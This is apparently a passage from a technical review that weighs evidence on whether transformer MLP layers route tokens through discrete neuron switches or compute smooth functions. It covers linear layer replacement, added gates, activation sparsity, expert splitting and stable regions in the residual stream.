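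Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. At the end of training, quadratic polynomials explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial images drawn from a mixture of normal distributions that imitates the digits. An exact quadratic fit would have taken too much computation, since an image of 784 pixels has 307,720 products of pairs of pixels. They therefore calculated the coefficients for a simpler input distribution and improved them by gradient descent on the artificial images.

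The approximations also predicted how the original network would respond to altered images. Belrose and Rigg found the directions in pixel space that mattered most in the linear fit and removed them from the test images. Removing four of them brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it nearly to chance, although a person could still read the digits.

Every neuron in this network has an exact on/off boundary, yet the network's output is close to a smooth function. Hard gates are therefore compatible with the continuous reading on data of this kind. The result does not contradict Balogh's fits, because the 95% refers to the whole output, including whatever a linear map can explain, while Balogh tried to predict only what a linear map had missed. Images of digits are also much simpler than text, and Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work.

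A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, entry by entry, so it is purely quadratic and has no neurons that switch on or off. Transformers trained with such layers perform about as well as those with common gated units. So language modelling does not seem to require on/off neurons, though a model trained with GELU might still use its neurons as switches.

### Replacing layers with linear maps

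In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh replaced one MLP layer at a time with its best linear fit in six GPT-2 and Pythia models, which did not include GPT-2 Small. The table gives the smallest and largest rise in perplexity among the layers he tested in each model.

| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
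| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

In most layers of the two GPT-2 models, the switching of thousands of neurons thus adds only a few per cent to what one fixed matrix achieves. Balogh suggests that the Pythia models depend more on nonlinearity because their attention and MLP layers run in parallel on the same input, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP's input already includes the attention layer's output.

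A linear map can fit an MLP layer closely and still hurt the model's predictions when it replaces that layer. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports that a linear map explained 96% of the variance in the output of a Llama model's first MLP layer, but replacing the layer with that map raised perplexity by 76. In GPT-2, replacing a layer near the start raised perplexity by 0.77, and replacing one near the end raised it by 4.70. A small error can have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it, which is another reason not to treat ‖δ‖ as a measure of need.

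### A gate added afterwards

Balogh then added a gate to each layer, which sends a token through either the linear map or the full MLP. The gate is a logistic regression on the layer's input, with one weight per input number and a constant. To train it, he calculated how much the linear map increased the loss for each token. He labeled tokens at or below the median increase as suitable for the linear map and the rest as needing the MLP. In the GPT-2 models, such gates sent 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear map and increased perplexity by less than 1%.

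Most of this success comes from how little the replacement hurts the model's predictions. In the middle of GPT-2 Medium, for example, it raised the loss by only 0.003 nats on the median token, though by at least 0.45 nats on the worst 5%. Replacing the MLP in any one of layers 2 to 15 for every token raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, so sending a random 40% of tokens through the linear map should raise it by roughly 0.6% to 1%. The trained gates did somewhat better than this estimate for random selection. In layer 9 of GPT-2 Medium, a gate that sent 35% of tokens through the linear map lowered perplexity by 0.1%.

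The gate adds a choice that the original model doesn't make, since the original has no linear map to choose and sends every token through all its neurons. One can add a gate even to a function that makes no choices, so a working gate is not enough to show that the model already contains experts, which is how Balogh describes the result. For example, the straight line that best fits x² between 0 and 1 is x − 1/6, and it is within 0.05 of the curve for about 37% of inputs. A gate could send those inputs through the line and the rest through the curve, although x² is one smooth function. The gate in GPT-2 Small would be evidence of routing in the original model only if its choices matched the states of particular neurons and switching those neurons had the corresponding effect.

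In a later experiment, Balogh retrained GPT-2 Medium with linear maps in four layers and then trained gates that blend each linear map with the original MLP. Perplexity fell by 17.3%, compared with 14.8% for an ordinary model that received the same amount of extra training. After training, the gates averaged 0.356 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that they mix the linear map and the MLP more than they choose between them.

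He also infers that the nonlinear MLPs in these layers were harmful, because the model improved after he replaced them. But with the linear maps alone, perplexity fell by only 13.5%, less than it fell in the ordinary model. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* supports the same objection. After the same further training, perplexity ended 6.92 below its starting point with a linear map in an early GPT-2 layer, and 20.70 below with the original MLP.

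### Predicting which tokens need the MLP

If a layer routed tokens by simple linguistic conditions, the same words should tend to need the MLP in different texts. Balogh found almost no correlation between function words and the actual increases in loss (0.002 in layer 1 of GPT-2 Medium and 0.05 in the last layer). He had initially thought that his gates separated function words from content words, because the gates' weights correlated with that distinction.

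He also listed 221 tokens that had needed the MLP in layer 12, judged by their average increase in loss over at least ten occurrences. He found 149 of them again in other Wikipedia articles, but only 31.5% of those still qualified, and the correlation between their old and new averages was 0.04. The correlation was −0.06 in a collection of fiction.

These correlations probably understate how stable the tokens are. An average of ten values is unreliable when a few tokens lose a lot and most lose almost nothing, and Balogh computed the correlations only for tokens he had selected for their high averages. But a gate given only the token's embedding, its vector before any context is added, also did poorly. In the last layer it reached an AUC of 0.567, compared with 0.605 for a gate given only what context had added and 0.609 for one given everything. These results are evidence against a program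 in which the identity of the current word selects the branch, at least in GPT-2 Medium.

These results do not count against routing by context, even though the best gate was also weak. The increase in loss for a token depends on which word comes next, and neither the gate nor the MLP has that information. If the model assigns two words equal probability, the linear map may raise the loss when one follows and lower it when the other does. No on/off pattern could predict which will happen. Averaging the increase over the model's own predictions for the next word would remove that source of noise and test both the added gate and the model's own neurons more fairly.

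## Evidence from larger language models

Balogh repeated the consensus analysis on GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters, 4,096 neurons per MLP layer) and GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters, 5,120 neurons per MLP layer). In GPT-2 Small, neuron 2123 fires mostly when the seven consensus neurons are silent, and the layer's output vector is then much longer. He reports that this pattern does not replicate cleanly in the larger models. The table gives his results on 200,000 tokens for each model.

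| Consensus neurons firing | Medium, layer 11: share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Output norm | Large, layer 35: share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 1.7% | 25.6 | 57.6% | 1.6% | 40.8 |
| 1 | 35.1% | 1.9% | 25.3 | 33.9% | 3.0% | 43.7 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.7% | 26.9 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 46.6 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 27.7 | 1.0% | 10.1% | 47.0 |
| 4 | none listed | | | 0.1% | 8.3% | 48.8 |

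### The same numbers for different neurons

These results cannot show that the structure is missing, because Balogh tested the neurons with the same index numbers as the eight in GPT-2 Small. Those numbers are arbitrary, since reordering the neurons of an MLP layer, together with their weights, leaves the layer's output unchanged. Neuron 2123 of GPT-2 Medium is therefore no more related to neuron 2123 of GPT-2 Small than any other neuron is. Balogh acknowledges in an appendix that these are different neurons and leaves a proper search to future work.

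The firing rates confirm the mismatch. The seven "consensus" neurons fire for about 7% of tokens on average in both larger models, compared with 74.5% in GPT-2 Small, so they are not on by default in the larger models. Layer 11 is also a poor match in GPT-2 Medium, because it is the last layer of GPT-2 Small but lies in the middle of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, and the middle layers of GPT-2 Small had no consensus neurons either.

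Balogh describes GPT-2 Large as having a mild version of the gradient, but it runs in the opposite direction. Neuron 2123 fires more often as more of the other seven neurons fire, and the output norm also rises. These eight neurons are effectively an arbitrary choice, so the result mainly shows that neurons in one layer can vary together even if nobody selected them for doing so.

In another experiment on GPT-2 Medium, reported in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh looked for areas of activation space where tokens consistently need the MLP or consistently do without it. This test did not depend on neuron numbers. He took the inputs to three MLP layers for 15,000 tokens, reduced them to 50 dimensions and grouped them into 20 clusters. No cluster clearly fit either description, because the need for the MLP varied far more within clusters than its average differed from zero. This is evidence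 against the tokens forming a few well-separated groups with different needs. It is weaker evidence against routing by particular neurons, because Balogh clustered the inputs rather than the neurons' on/off patterns, and the 50 dimensions kept only 37% of the variance in the middle layer.

### Whether sharp switching comes from limited capacity

Under Balogh's capacity hypothesis, sharp switching in GPT-2 Small comes from a shortage of neurons, so it should disappear in models with wider layers. He considers the results from GPT-2 Medium and Large consistent with this, but they cannot support the hypothesis if he tested the wrong neurons.

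"Capacity" is also ambiguous. All three GPT-2 models have four MLP neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so the larger models' layers are not wider relative to their inputs. The larger models also have more layers, so their computation could be spread across more steps.

His proposed tests use narrower versions of GPT-2 and pruned larger models. To isolate width, the narrower models should keep the same residual stream and number of layers. Each model would need its own search for exception and consensus neurons. Each search should cover the same number of candidates, because the best eight of 5,120 neurons will tend to look more striking by chance than the best eight of 3,072.

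Model size alone does not predict how much a layer depends on its nonlinearity. When Balogh replaced the first MLP layer with its best linear fit, perplexity rose by 1.8% in GPT-2 Large, by 17% in Pythia-160M and by 513% in Pythia-2.8B, the largest of the three. These results are not a direct test of the hypothesis, because a layer can depend on a smooth nonlinearity as well as on switches. But they make it unlikely that larger models become smoother throughout.

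### Most neurons are off most of the time

Research on efficiency offers evidence from many more models. It builds on activation sparsity, where only a small share of a layer's neurons are active for any one input. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured this sparsity in T5, a language model with ReLU neurons, and in image transformers. About half the neurons in T5-Base were active before training, compared with an average of 2.7% after training, or about 83 of the 3,072 in each layer.

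Different tokens activate different neurons. Li and colleagues found that 93.5% of neurons in the first layer of a trained T5 model fired for less than a tenth of roughly 410,000 tokens. None was permanently off, so the sparsity does not come from dead neurons.

They also varied the width of T5's MLP layers and kept the rest of the model the same, much as a test of the capacity hypothesis would. Wider layers had more active neurons, but these made up a smaller percentage of the layer. This result is about how often neurons are on, and it gives little evidence about whether they form a consensus.

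Sparsity makes the weak sense of routing easier to see, because with 3% of neurons active, each token uses a small part of the layer's weights, and that part varies between tokens. However, sparsity is not evidence that the choice of neurons is meaningful. When Li and colleagues trained an image transformer on random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Sparsity also appeared with random images. They suggest that sparsity comes from the training process, and show in a simplified model that the first training steps push activations down.

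### Splitting a trained layer into experts

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, asked whether the neurons that are on together form groups, like the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer. They used versions of T5 fine-tuned for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or answering questions about a passage. Their best method worked in three steps:

1. For every pair of neurons in a layer, multiply their outputs whenever both are on and add up the products over the training inputs.
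2. Divide the neurons into groups of 32 so that pairs with high totals mostly end up in the same group. In T5-Large, this turns 4,096 neurons into 128 experts.
3. Train a small network to predict each group's total activation from the layer's input, and run only the groups with the highest predictions.

After the division, running all the experts gives exactly the original output. By running only some of them, Zhang and colleagues kept over 95% of the original performance with 10% to 30% of the MLP parameters. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, kept nearly 98% of its performance with 10% to 20% of the neurons.

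A short calculation suggests that the groups capture a real tendency of some neurons to be active together. If each neuron were on for 3% of inputs, independently of the others, about 62% of all groups of 32 would contain at least one active neuron, and running a fifth of the groups would miss many active neurons. But the calculation treats all active neurons as equally important. If a few strongly active neurons provide most of the output, a good router could select the groups containing them even if the groups were random. Zhang and colleagues found that grouping by joint activation worked better than random grouping, which is more relevant to routing than the 95% figure. The tasks were also undemanding in that a sentiment classifier has only two possible answers, so it can lose much of its internal detail and still answer correctly.

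Grouping neurons into experts also does not sort the activation patterns into groups. Strong routing needs a few kinds of pattern, each with its own map. If a layer runs 26 of its 128 experts for each token, there are about 10²⁷ possible selections. The data will use only a small fraction of these, but the experts could still combine in a great many ways, each contributing a little to a graded result. Finding experts is therefore a step towards a shorter description of the layer, but the map test would still have to compare the selections that occur.

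### How much current models can skip

Most current language models use SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated unit and finds in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. In these layers, each neuron's gate multiplies a second number computed from the same input, and almost no values are exactly zero. Sparsity then depends on how many small values one can set to zero before the model gets worse.

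Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured activation sparsity with one rule. For each token, they kept just enough of a vector's largest entries to make up a chosen share of the sum of its absolute values, and set the rest to zero. They applied the rule in every MLP layer at once and looked for the largest share of zeros at which the model kept 99% of its accuracy, averaged over nine tasks.

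They did this separately for the gates, for the products that form the neurons' final outputs, and for the layer's input vector. The table gives the share of entries that were unnecessary in each model.

| Model | Neuron outputs | Gates | Layer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47% | 17% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% | 29% |
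| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% | 51% |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model thus needs nearly half its neurons for each token, far more than the 3% that were on in T5. Szatkowski and colleagues consider their values a lower bound on sparsity, since rules tailored to each layer might remove more. Larger models and models further trained to follow instructions could generally work with more of their neuron outputs set to zero. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B could do without 84% of them.

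The layer input column works as a control. The inputs to an MLP layer have not passed through that layer's gates, yet in several models more of these inputs than gates could be set to zero. Tolerance for zeros is therefore not a sign of switches, because it can also mean that a vector has many small entries that hardly matter. The gap between the first two columns is also a problem for on/off descriptions of these models, because a neuron with a small gate can still matter if the number it multiplies is large.

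The same gap creates a practical problem. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) points out that the final product contains information from both factors but is available too late to avoid computing either. It therefore uses the gate, or the other factor, as an "early routing signal" for choosing which neurons to run. "Routing" here means skipping neurons to save computation, which an engineer can do whether or not the original model makes distinct choices. Szatkowski and colleagues put the speed-up from such methods at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times.

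The activation function used in training also affects how sparse a model is. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a SwiGLU-type model with ReLU made about 80% of the gated values exactly zero but left the model uncompetitive. It also reports that combining this fine-tuning with training that randomly varies the activation function gave high sparsity and competitive performance. So a language model can work well with hard gates, but that does not mean that the soft gates of ordinary models already act as switches.

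### Experts in gated layers

*ExpertWeaver* (2026) looks for expert-like groups of neurons in trained models with gated units, without further training. It measures how much each neuron's activity varies across tasks. It puts neurons that are active across all tasks into one shared expert and groups the more specialised ones into several other experts by their activation patterns. Each new token goes to the experts whose typical gate values best match its own. The balance between general and specialised neurons varies from layer to layer.

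Specialisation by task is relevant to the information test because it links the gates to a named condition. But tasks also differ in vocabulary and format, so the test needs to control for both. A neuron that responds to digits will look specialised for mathematics even if it has no part in selecting a mathematical computation.

Calling parts of a network "experts" does not necessarily mean that tokens are routed between them. Novikov (2025), in *MLPMoE*, cuts the weight matrices of an MLP layer into slices and adds up the slices' outputs. This turns any MLP, even an untrained one, into a "mixture of experts" by arithmetic alone, and all tokens use the same slices. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Novikov then removed about 20% of the MLP parameters, which changed perplexity by about 2%. This is a useful baseline because the same parameters are removed for every token, so only savings beyond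 those of fixed pruning can come from treating tokens differently.

In models with explicit routers, which neurons matter still varies within a layer, at a much finer scale than the choice between experts. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of its 128 experts per layer for each token. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the share of neurons within its experts that could be set to zero without much loss in performance was comparable to that in ordinary models.

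### Stable regions in the residual stream

Instead of starting from neurons, one can look for places where a small change inside the model causes a large change in its output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of each prompt. Calling these vectors A and B, they replaced A with

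A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and ran the remaining layers in the context of the first prompt. For each α they measured how far the vector leaving the last layer had moved from its original position, as a share of the distance at α = 1. If the output changed at a constant rate, the graph would be a straight line with a slope of 1.

One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, the output hardly changed near either end of the path and jumped in between. The difference in score between the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve. For prompts identical except for similar final words, such as "mist" and "dust", the graph was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, where small changes barely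 affect the output, and that different kinds of prompt occupy different regions.

They then compared Qwen2 and OLMo models of different sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical curve was steeper in larger models. It was nearly straight in untrained models and steepened during training, and the steepening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. On two-dimensional slices through three activations, the outputs blended smoothly at first, then formed patches with clear borders as training went on.

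This is the best evidence for something discrete in larger models, because it concerns the output and includes an untrained control. It is also evidence against a broad form of the capacity hypothesis, that larger models make smoother transitions. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they do not explain the exception.

Whether the regions reflect meaning is less clear. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, even when the passages had nothing else in common, while pairs with a slope above 10 had different last tokens. After only one layer, the vector at the last position probably still represents mainly the token there, so many of the regions may correspond to tokens. The "mist" and "dust" example suggests that similar tokens can share a region, but the contrast between similar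 and dissimilar prompts was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. When the replacement came after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where context has had more influence, the jump was gentler but still clear.

### One jump and hundreds of switches

Janiak and colleagues compared the stable regions with the polytopes of Black and colleagues by counting how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had a different sign at the two ends of a path. Hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates did, although the output typically jumped only once. The researchers infer that a stable region contains many polytopes, but acknowledge that this evidence about size is indirect. Qwen2's gates are smooth, so a sign change only approximates crossing a ReLU region boundary.

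The count does not show where along the path the gates changed, but either possibility counts against treating individual neurons' boundaries as decisions. If the changes were spread along the path, most happened on its flat parts and barely affected the output. If they were concentrated at the jump, hundreds of gates switched together, and no single boundary marks the choice. In that case, the jump could even have caused the switching, since an abrupt change in an earlier layer would alter the last layer's input and many of its gates at once.

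A jump of this kind can occur without region boundaries. Suppose attention divides its weight between two positions, and the difference between their scores moves evenly from −20 to 20 along the path. The weight on the second position then follows a smooth curve whose steepest slope is 10, as steep as the pairs described above. Small effects across many layers can also produce a jump. If each of the 23 layers after the first stretched differences near the middle of the path by 10%, the total stretch would be 1.1²³, or about 9, and the model would appear to make a sharp choice even though no single layer made one.

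### What lies between natural activations

A path between two activations may pass through vectors that no text produces. A jump there could mean that the model distinguishes two kinds of input, or that later layers move an unusual vector towards a typical one. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) supports the second explanation. It measures how fast the output changes as an activation rotates slightly, and finds barriers of rapid change between natural activations. Artificial activations generally share one basin, with no such barriers between them. The barriers therefore depend on where the natural activations lie, which a random division of the space would not explain.

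*From Directions to Regions* (2026) maps those locations by describing the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as overlapping clusters, each with its own main directions of variation. Some clusters contain a few specific tokens and others a broad theme. Gemma's clusters tend to follow token types, while Llama's tend to follow meaning. The clusters are defined by where activations are dense rather than by where the output is stable, and a model of this kind will divide even a continuous cloud of activations into clusters. Measuring the output while moving between activations, first within one cluster and then between clusters, would show whether it jumps at the clusters' borders.

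Stable regions also differ from strong routing because small changes to an input have little effect inside them. A router sends an input through one of several maps, and changes to the input still affect the result. A model with stable regions behaves more like the vector quantiser from the spline theory, which replaces every input in a cell with the same code. A model could sort its activations in this way without applying clearly different maps to them.

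Repeating the interpolation with parts of the model frozen would test whether MLP gates produce the jumps. One run would hold every gate at its value for the first prompt and let attention respond normally, and another would hold attention fixed and let the gates respond. If the jump survived with frozen gates, the gates would not be necessary for it. If it disappeared, one could release the gates in groups and look for the smallest set that restores it. A small set that worked for many pairs of prompts would be a good candidate for a switch. If restoring the jump took hundreds of gates across many layers, and a different selection for each pair, there would be no short list of conditions to read off the neurons.
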